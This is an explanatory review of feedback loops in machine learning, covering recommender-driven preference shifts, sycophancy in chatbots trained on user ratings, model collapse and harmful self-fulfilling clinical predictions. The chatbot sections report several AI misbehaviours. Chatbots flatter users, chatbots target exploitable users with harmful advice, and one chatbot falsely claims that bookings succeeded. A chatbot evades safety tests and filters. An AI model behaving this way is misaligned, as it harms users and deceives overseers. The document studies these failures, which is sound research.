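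As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. If an agent improves its environment, the next agent to arrive gets the benefit. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in both tests. But with only ten agents and replacement after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

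In a more realistic simulation of a news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article, population-based training made the site's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership and readers' interests faster. The extra shift appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak prototype might pass a test that a better version would fail. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think it is an unsuitable remedy for this problem because the copies of the site drift apart and come to need different recommendations.

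By design, showing readers an article in the simulation always increased their interest in its topic, so the simulation can't measure how much real readers change. It does show that engineers can increase such changes by altering the training method without altering the objective.

### Removing the reward that flows through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes the system's objective instead. The paper calls part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for that part and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. The method gives the system no credit for reward that reaches it through the delicate part.

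Let Z_a be the reader's taste after the system takes action a, and Z_ā the taste they would have had after some default action ā. An ordinary system maximises E[U(a, Z_a)]. A *path-specific objective* replaces this with

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The action can still raise the score directly, but any change it makes to the reader's taste no longer counts. In the invented news feed, the angry posts would score 40% every month, because the original reader would click on 40% of them. The varied posts would score 50%, so the system would choose them.

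Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10 points. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long path because its objective gives it no reason to push the person. If the agent also makes random moves 10% of the time and pushes the person in by accident, it adapts and takes the short path.

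They also reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating readers' interests as delicate but their loyalty to the site as legitimate to earn. They tried three ways of choosing the default interests. One kept readers' interests fixed at their starting values, another applied a simple rule for how interests normally develop, and the third simulated a recommender that chose at random. All three slowed the drift in interests by a similar amount without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. Context swapping reduced the drift at first, because it slowed learning, but eventually increased it.

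Interests still drifted under every method, even with random recommendations, because simulated readers came to like whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives remove the reward for changing people, so they are safe only if the changes that happen anyway are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it seems hard to prove.

The objective is also hard to calculate. Calculating it requires knowing how a reader would respond to months of angry posts if their taste had developed as though they had never seen them, and no experiment can produce such a reader. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. In practice, designers would need a simulation of their users, and its accuracy would limit how well the method worked.

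### Estimating and penalising changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose building such a simulation from past records before a new recommender goes live. They train a model on what users saw and chose. At each step, the model estimates the user's current preferences, and a formula assumed in advance turns those preferences into probabilities of choosing each item. Engineers can then let the new recommender interact with the model and watch how the simulated preferences change.

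The next problem is to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues choose some developments they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them, rather than trying to list the bad changes. In one such development, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In another, they change as they would with random recommendations, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. The researchers then judge every recommended item by how much the user would value it under each of three sets of preferences (actual, initial and natural) and add up the results.

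They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The figures below are average total values for recommenders trained directly on those users:

| Recommender | Under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

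Without a penalty, the long-term recommender satisfied its users' changed preferences but offered almost nothing they would have valued at the start. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced the value under users' actual preferences by about 30%, a loss that a company paid per click would notice.

The results were similar when Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the learned model of users. The model ranked the policies correctly but overestimated the harmful one, the unpenalised policy trained in simulation, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Engineers might therefore trust such a model to compare recommenders but not to decide whether one is safe enough. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that manipulating preferences would be rewarded, and assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices.

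Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty can be outweighed by the gain from changing the reader. Suppose the news reader's natural taste is the same as their initial one. The varied posts then score 50 under each of the three sets of preferences, or 150 in total. The angry posts score 65 + 40 + 40 = 145, so the system chooses the varied ones. But if the reader's new taste led them to click on 90% of angry posts instead of 70%, the angry posts would score about 162 and the system would choose them.

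Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that a system penalised for changes in people's preferences may benefit from keeping them from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to do that, but echo chambers can still form as a side effect.

### A tutor that is supposed to change its pupil

Some systems are meant to change people. Suppose a maths tutoring system is scored by a pupil's mark in a weekly test. Without help, the pupil would get 40%. A good lesson would raise the mark to 70% by improving the pupil's understanding. If the system leaked the answers instead, the pupil would get 60% but learn nothing.

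The graph test cannot distinguish education from manipulation. It finds an incentive to control the pupil's understanding because that understanding lies on the path from the lesson to the mark. If the mark also depends on the pupil's confidence, the test finds the same kind of incentive to control that confidence.

A path-specific objective that treated the pupil's understanding as delicate would train the system to leak answers, because it would score the lesson at 40%, as if the pupil had learned nothing, and the leaked answers at 60%. The designer has to let understanding count toward the score and treat something else as delicate, such as the pupil's dependence on the tutor. Farquhar and colleagues call this choice a complicated ethical decision.

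Context swapping would send each tutor to a new pupil after every lesson, so no tutor would get credit for a lesson that helped the pupil a month later. If a pupil who had hated algebra came to enjoy it, a preference penalty would still score the exercises badly, because it uses the pupil's initial preferences. The designer could add an interest in maths to the list of safe changes, but would first have to decide that this change is good.

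*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines whether a better general objective could avoid such choices. It compares eight natural definitions of what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Chatbots can also raise their scores through people's reactions. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely. If users give the ratings, a reply can earn a high rating by being useful or by making the user feel flattered or vindicated. *Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

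In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

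OpenAI's checks before release included an A/B test, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, finishing on 25 April. It changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The A/B test could not have settled the matter, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the training had rewarded. If flattery raises ratings, a randomised comparison will correctly show that the flattering model gets higher ratings. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings were to blame.

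*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner comparison at Meta. Users of its chatbot could attach a heart to a reply, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They produced three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and randomly assigned users to them. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

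The moderate weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbots' tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the larger one.

The chatbots also learned to say "bye" more often. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the version with the largest weight sometimes repeated it in reply to gibberish. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Much of this link was probably due to confounding, because users tended to give hearts at the end of conversations, when chatbots also say goodbye. The chatbots were nevertheless trained as if saying "bye" caused users to give hearts.

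Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. That is also only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatbots may simply give more hearts and stay active longer. The experiment showed that training on a reaction can produce more of it, but it didn't measure whether users' beliefs or decisions changed.

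### Finding the users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked how far such training could go if some users rewarded harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly.

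In the four situations tested, simulated users talked about personal problems such as drug use, asked for help with a booking, sought advice on whether to do something harmful for the first time, or asked political questions. When every user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users to take drugs if they wanted to, claimed to have made bookings when the booking tool had failed, and agreed with extreme political views.

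The advice situation comes closest to a system gaining by changing a person. Users who went ahead with the harmful action had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks and make the action more likely. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of users exploitable. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. A calculation with invented ratings shows why training favours this. Suppose harmful encouragement raises an exploitable user's rating by half a point and lowers everybody else's by half a point. Encouraging everyone lowers the average by 0.48 points, but encouraging only the exploitable 2% raises it by 0.01. Even a gain this small pushes training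 towards targeting those users.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the problem. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking situation the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, a harm the filter was less likely to catch. Training still rewarded the chatbot for avoiding bad ratings, and the filter had blocked only one way of doing so.

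The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiments can't show how many real people would. They argue that a small minority would be enough. They also expected training over longer conversations to produce more manipulation, but found no significant increase in exploratory tests of up to ten steps. They attributed this to unstable training. Ratings from paid annotators would make targeting harder, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it, but it could still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

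### Ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of these problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. An automated tool rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. False beliefs usually came from Claude agreeing with what users already suspected, and Claude seldom invented facts.

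In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on these ratings alone would tend to favour the replies in such conversations, but the result does not establish that past training caused those replies. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and users who come for reassurance may be more at risk and more likely to give a thumbs-up. Risky conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why.

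The researchers found a small number of users who seemed to have been harmed. Some had sent messages drafted by the assistant and regretted it, saying the words were not their own. Others had adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, and had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of these people still believed the theories, so they might have given a thumbs-up even if asked for a rating after the harm. The researchers found nobody whose moral judgement had demonstrably changed, but they could detect such a change only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

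## Language models that take their own outputs as evidence

A chatbot's output becomes part of its input immediately, whereas a bank may wait a year for data on the results of its decisions. A language model generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text so far, including what it has just generated. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers a question about a research paper and, without information about who wrote it, guesses Maxwell. In the model's training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may continue as though a knowledgeable person had named Maxwell and repeat the guess as fact.

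In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this kind of error *self-delusion* and trace it to confounding. What the original writers knew influenced both what they wrote and what came next, but the model has only the writing.

### The prize or the frog

One of two closed boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

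The model predicts the expert perfectly. As soon as the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize, and it is always right. Now suppose that the model has to choose. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Write θ for the box that contains the prize and a for the box opened. If the model treats its own pick like one of the expert's, it infers that θ = 1, and it predicts

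P(prize | a = 1) = (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1

It would have been just as certain after picking box 2. If it treats the pick as an intervention, both arrangements remain equally likely:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = (1 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/2) = 1/2

This is the adjustment formula again, with the prize's location as the confounder. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence, shows where the two calculations differ. After the model sees the result o of opening the box, they give

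P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The intervention removes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen box a if the prize were in box θ. An expert's choice, unlike a random pick, is evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was. The last term appears in both lines, so the model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

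When a model makes repeated choices, the extra term can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 first and wins nothing. The loss should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the model counts its own choice as evidence, the choice multiplies the odds in favour of machine 3 by six, while the loss only divides them by three. The probability therefore rises to 33% despite the loss. In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, a model that made this mistake mostly played a wrong machine. The corrected model came to favour the best machine in all three of its runs.

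More records of the same kind do not remove the error. Song and Cai (2027) prove this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* for language models that act through several connected systems, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. An agent might learn from old records that a shipment follows a payment update, when a clerk had checked the stock and then made both happen. The agent would then mispredict what happens when it updates the payment itself. In their linear model, the error has a minimum size that depends on the hidden factor, and it spreads to later steps. If the prediction for one system is off by 2 units and the next system responds by 1.5 units for each, the second prediction will be off by 3.

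### Asking what the expert would have done

Ortega and colleagues' remedy uses two kinds of teaching signal. For events in the world, such as finding a frog, the model makes a prediction and then learns what happened. They call this *factual teaching*. For actions, the model predicts what the expert would do, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows θ, then says what they would have done in the model's situation, and training raises the probability the model gives to that action. This is *counterfactual teaching*, because the expert's action need not take place.

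In the box example, the model opens the wrong box half the time during training, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2 after its own pick. If it finds a frog in box 1 and gets a second try, the expert says "box 2", and the model learns to switch.

Records alone cannot provide the counterfactual signal. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model opens box 1, the record does not show what the model would have found. Switching to a record in which the expert opened box 1 would be a mistake, because the prize was in box 1 in that record. Even an archive of every possible sequence would have this limitation, and Ortega and colleagues describe training from records alone as an open problem.

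A chatbot also needs to track who wrote each part of a conversation, since the same word can be evidence when it comes from the user and an intervention when it comes from the model. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the two as different symbols. Three yes-or-no symbols then have 64 possible histories instead of eight.

This error does not arise if the model can see what the expert saw. If each box has a label showing its contents, conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same prediction. Likewise, a chatbot that has the paper's title page in its prompt does not need to infer the author from its own guess. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the context reveals most of the hidden factor, and large when the context is ambiguous and the model cannot look anything up.

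### Training on the consequences of one's own actions

Douglas and colleagues tested training the model further on its own attempts, a remedy that needs no expert. They first trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to play a game with a 15-switch padlock. The correct settings for the first ten switches were the same in every game. The settings for the other five changed each time, and only the experts who produced the training games knew them. Those experts never needed a second try, so the model learned to predict that the padlock would open after the last switches had moved.

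The researchers measured the gap between the model's predictions of success and the true probabilities, where zero means perfect agreement. The gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the model trained on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training corrected the model's predictions but could not provide the information that only the experts had.

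Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error about future actions. In a three-round card game, a player who chooses diamonds every time wins for certain, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time, and anyone else loses. Suppose a model learns from people who choose at random and then imitates the winners. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most people who did so made a mistake later. The model therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then always choose diamonds and win. If it keeps retraining on its own winning games, this share rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 100%. In a test on noughts and crosses, with a win scored as 1 and a draw as 1/2, two rounds of such retraining raised a small model's average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83.

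Reinforcement learning should help for the same reason, since its standard methods already treat actions as interventions, as in the second formula above. Douglas and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to turn language models into assistants, reduces self-delusion by training models on their own outputs. They did not test this, and their experiments used small models and simple games. The argument also depends on how well the reward tracks correctness. A padlock either opens or stays shut, but a person who can't check who wrote a paper might give a high rating to a confident "Maxwell". Training on users' ratings could preserve or even strengthen the error.

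### Generated text in the next model's training data

A false statement can outlast the conversation if somebody publishes it. Ortega and colleagues point out that a model retrained on text containing a lot of its own output would only confirm its biases. The next model is trained on the claim that Maxwell wrote the paper, and nothing in the text shows that the claim began as a guess.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of models trains on text from the one before. They call the resulting decline *model collapse*, and it begins with the loss of rare events. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words, and a model generates 10,000 words to train its successor. Even if the model has learned the original frequencies exactly, the word has a 37% chance of not appearing. The successor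 would then never use it, and neither would any later model. If every generation trains only on the previous one's output, random losses like this continue until a single word is left.

To test the effect in a language model, the researchers trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, from 115 to 34. They then had the model write a synthetic copy of the training articles, trained a new model on the copy, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, they reported "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This presumably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, since the first model's was already 34. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance degraded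 only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such studies throw away the old data at each step, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They compared the two situations in linear regression. Let E be the first model's expected error. After n generations,

error if new data replace old = E × n

error if data accumulate = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

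The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and about 1.63 times in the second. Accumulation helps because the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the training set when they arrive, so the random error they add is weighted by 1/i, which becomes 1/i² when squared.

Experiments showed a similar pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with between 9 million and 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with generated ones made each generation of models worse at predicting the original kind of story, while adding generated stories to the originals kept later models as good as the first or made them slightly better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed starting dataset more than that of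 human writing. In image models, errors still grew slowly when data accumulated, and generated faces lost details such as glasses.

In response, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argued that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argued in turn that a non-vanishing share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary. When data accumulate at a steady rate, the error can stay bounded even though the real share falls towards zero.

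Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for an error that keeps growing, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data. In the linear example, the error levels off at 1.64 times its original size, so the model has not collapsed in the first sense, but it is still worse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data can prevent collapse in well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely even when the original data stay in the training set. Keeping real data in every generation is less controversial as practical advice, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) includes it among the measures that reduce the problem.

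Keeping the original data limits the average error, but it does not correct a particular falsehood. If the original text never mentions who wrote the paper, nothing in it contradicts a thousand generated pages that name Maxwell as the author. Developers can leave out generated pages or give them less weight, but they have to guess which pages those are unless they have a record of what a model wrote. Such a record serves a similar purpose to logged propensities, which let an analyst correct for a policy's past choices.

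### What robust decisions reveal about an agent

Researchers disagree about whether training on text can teach a model to predict the effects of its actions. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's 2024 paper *Robust agents learn causal world models* addresses this question through an agent's behaviour. Its theorem applies to an agent that makes one decision in an environment described by a causal graph. If the agent makes the best decision under many different interventions on the environment's variables, including combinations of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its reward. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and it becomes more accurate as the agent's losses shrink.

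The umbrella decision shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 1 point and saves 4 points if it rains, so the agent should carry it when the chance of rain is above 25%. An experimenter makes it rain on a random fraction q of days, leaves the weather alone on the others, and tells the agent the value of q but not which days are which. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches 6.25%, the natural chance of rain r must satisfy

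0.0625 + 0.9375r = 0.25

This gives r = 20%. The experimenter can then force a barometer to show low pressure and repeat the test. If the agent still switches at 6.25%, it is deciding as if the barometer has no effect on rain. If it switches at a different point when the experimenter fills the sky with clouds, it is deciding as if clouds cause rain.

The theorem has strong assumptions. The agent must do well under a very wide range of changes, and the best decision must depend on which change has occurred. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of coincidences, such as two effects that cancel exactly. Most importantly for feedback loops, the agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its reward. The umbrella decision meets this condition, but the bank's choice of interest rate does not, so the theorem doesn't cover the bank's problem directly.

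It describes only what must be true of an agent that is already robust, so it also does not show that any existing language model has learned a causal model. Testing for robustness means putting a model in situations where familiar patterns no longer hold, and a good score on familiar questions is weak evidence of robustness.

### Recalling causes and discovering them

A language model can answer that smoking causes cancer because its training text contains that claim. *CausaLab* (2026) describes the "causal parrot" concern that a model may succeed through memorised facts or verbal clues without being able to work out a new causal relationship. Recalled knowledge is useful for drawing a causal graph, but nobody has yet written down how a bank's new model affects customers.

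Several tests from 2026 therefore make recall useless. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings as variable names. An agent gets a budget for observations and experiments, and has to find the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. A good experiment changes one variable while holding the others fixed. If the others can change too, the agent measures the variable's total effect and may mistake an indirect cause for a direct one.

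OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran such controlled experiments without being told to, and in one comparison it found exactly the right set of causes in every task. Less capable models often failed before they had any useful evidence to interpret. Across thirteen models, some from older generations, 94.4% of the traceable errors in tasks with linear effects came from the design of the experiments. These tasks are easier than many real problems in one respect: the agent can observe every variable, so there are no hidden confounders.

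*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem. A production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to perform badly. The agent has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments before recommending a repair. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reveal the answer. A repair works if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. To pass the whole test, the agent must also explain the cause of the fault.

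GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The table covers six of the nine kinds of fault and shows how often each model's repairs worked, whether or not its explanation was right.

| Kind of fault | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported result but not the true one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
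| Confounding makes the correlation point the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes both need a repair | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The GPT figures come from only six systems of each kind, with three attempts at each, so small differences mean little. Even so, the models clearly do more than follow correlations, since they often found a working repair when the correlation pointed the wrong way. They almost never found one when the problem had two separate causes or required treating groups differently, and many decisions about people have both features.

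The experiment records show where the agents went wrong. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control in isolation in 94% of cases but tried a complete working repair in only 50%. Its failed attempts usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed at the earlier step, testing a relevant control in isolation in 59% of cases. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working repair in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra over three runs. The program succeeded because it followed up the correlations with experiments, though it was poor at explaining the fault.

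Models do better when they are given the causal question than when they have to choose it. In a second part of the same study, agents answered specific causal questions and chose actions to meet stated goals. With a setup that separated planning from analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of the main tasks right and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91%. GPT-6 Astra got 41% with that setup and 77% with a simpler one, so the results depend heavily on how engineers connect a model to its tools.

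A model can also choose the right variables and still get the estimate wrong. In *CauProphet*, Wu and Lu (2026) gave 800 observations from an invented system with eleven variables to an ordinary agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The agent found a valid set of variables to adjust for but got the direction of every effect wrong. When the researchers gave the same model causal analysis software and a structured way to record and revise its hypotheses, it got the direction right in all nine tests across three systems.

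The repair test also shows how much an agent can depend on its own earlier outputs. At each turn, agents saw the latest result and the notes they had written on the previous turn, and could also run code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history instead, its pass rate rose from 41% in the first run to 56%. The notes may have left things out or contained mistaken conclusions that the agent later treated as findings, but the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

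## Checking for harm after deployment

Operators usually check whether a deployed model's predictions are still accurate, which is a sensible test if the model only forecasts. When predictions also decide who gets help, accuracy can rise because people denied help do as badly as the model predicted, or fall because a warning prevented the predicted event. An operator who relies on accuracy may therefore keep a harmful system or withdraw a useful one.

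### A harmful policy with a rising AUC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will live another six months, and treats only those with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

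Suppose 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with it and 20% without it.

| Patients | Survivors when the centre treated everyone | Survivors under the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow tumours | 70 | 70 |
| 100 with fast tumours | 40 | 20 |
| All 200 | 110 (55%) | 90 (45%) |

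The centre then checks the model's AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. For a model that makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better prediction and the share of non-survivors who had the worse one.

Before: ½ × (70/110 + 60/90) ≈ 0.65

After: ½ × (70/90 + 80/110) ≈ 0.75

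Twenty more patients die, yet the model looks better because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. These figures cover only survival, and a real centre would also need to weigh the side effects that untreated patients avoid.

Taking radiotherapy away from the fast group would have exactly the same effect on survival and AUC even if it helped patients with slow tumours just as much, because they receive it under both policies. In simulations with a range of plausible treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

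Such a policy can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for allocating ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. The model predicts that patients who have had a stem-cell transplant have less than a 10% chance of survival, so the hospital stops offering them the machine. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show the improvement, because none of these patients would be receiving ECMO.

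### What a change in AUC can reveal

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC means harm, under strict assumptions. They assume that there is one treatment and two groups of patients, and that the mixture of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and it now treats only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. Only one group's treatment therefore changes, and the change in AUC depends on whether that group's outcomes move towards or away from the other group's.

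| Predicted outcome | Whom the hospital treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, such as a heart attack | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Good, such as survival | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Good, such as survival | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre's rising AUC is a sign of harm because its model predicted a good outcome and the centre used to treat everyone. If a hospital starts giving preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, a falling AUC would be a good sign.

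The table is more useful as a warning than as a test, because few hospitals have treated everyone or no one, and the AUC also changes when other kinds of care improve or different patients arrive. High accuracy before deployment does not rule out harm, because the result holds no matter how well the model predicted the old records.

### Why perfect calibration can be a bad sign

Operators also check *calibration*, or whether predicted probabilities match observed rates. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 40% chance of survival, 40% of them survive. The radiotherapy model was calibrated while the centre treated everyone. After deployment, only 20% of the fast group survived, so a calibration check would have caught the change. But the check would have found an equally large error if the model had led to better treatment and 60% had survived.

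Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for the same two-group setting. If a model is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, its deployment did not change either group's outcomes. Calibration on the old records means that each group's prediction equals its old outcome rate, and calibration afterwards means that it equals the new rate. The two rates must therefore be the same. With π_0 for the old treatment policy and π_f for the new one, the change in a group's rate is

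[π_f(x) − π_0(x)] × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

This is zero only if the group's treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the group. The theorem is compatible with performative stability because a stable model needs to fit only the data that follow its own deployment.

The paper concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is slightly too strong. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 70% and 40%, the model would have remained calibrated, and a hundred patients would have avoided the side effects. The proof also relies on each group having its own prediction. When many kinds of patients share a predicted risk, harm to some can cancel out benefits to others, so the model can still look perfectly calibrated.

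### When successful warnings spoil the next model

In a hypothetical hospital ward, a model flags 100 of every 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 50% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others would deteriorate. Prompt care reduces the risk for flagged patients to 10%. Over three years, the staff come to trust the warnings.

| Year | Warnings the staff act on | Deteriorations among flagged patients | Deteriorations among others | AUC |
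|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50 | 45 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Half | 30 | 45 | 0.66 |
| 3 | All | 10 | 45 | 0.54 |

The model prevents 40 deteriorations in the third year, when its AUC is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A hospital that sees only the AUC may decide to retrain the model. The retrained model learns from the third year's records that the flagged pattern carries a 10% risk. If the staff act only on risks above 20%, they stop giving these patients extra care, and the risk returns to 50%.

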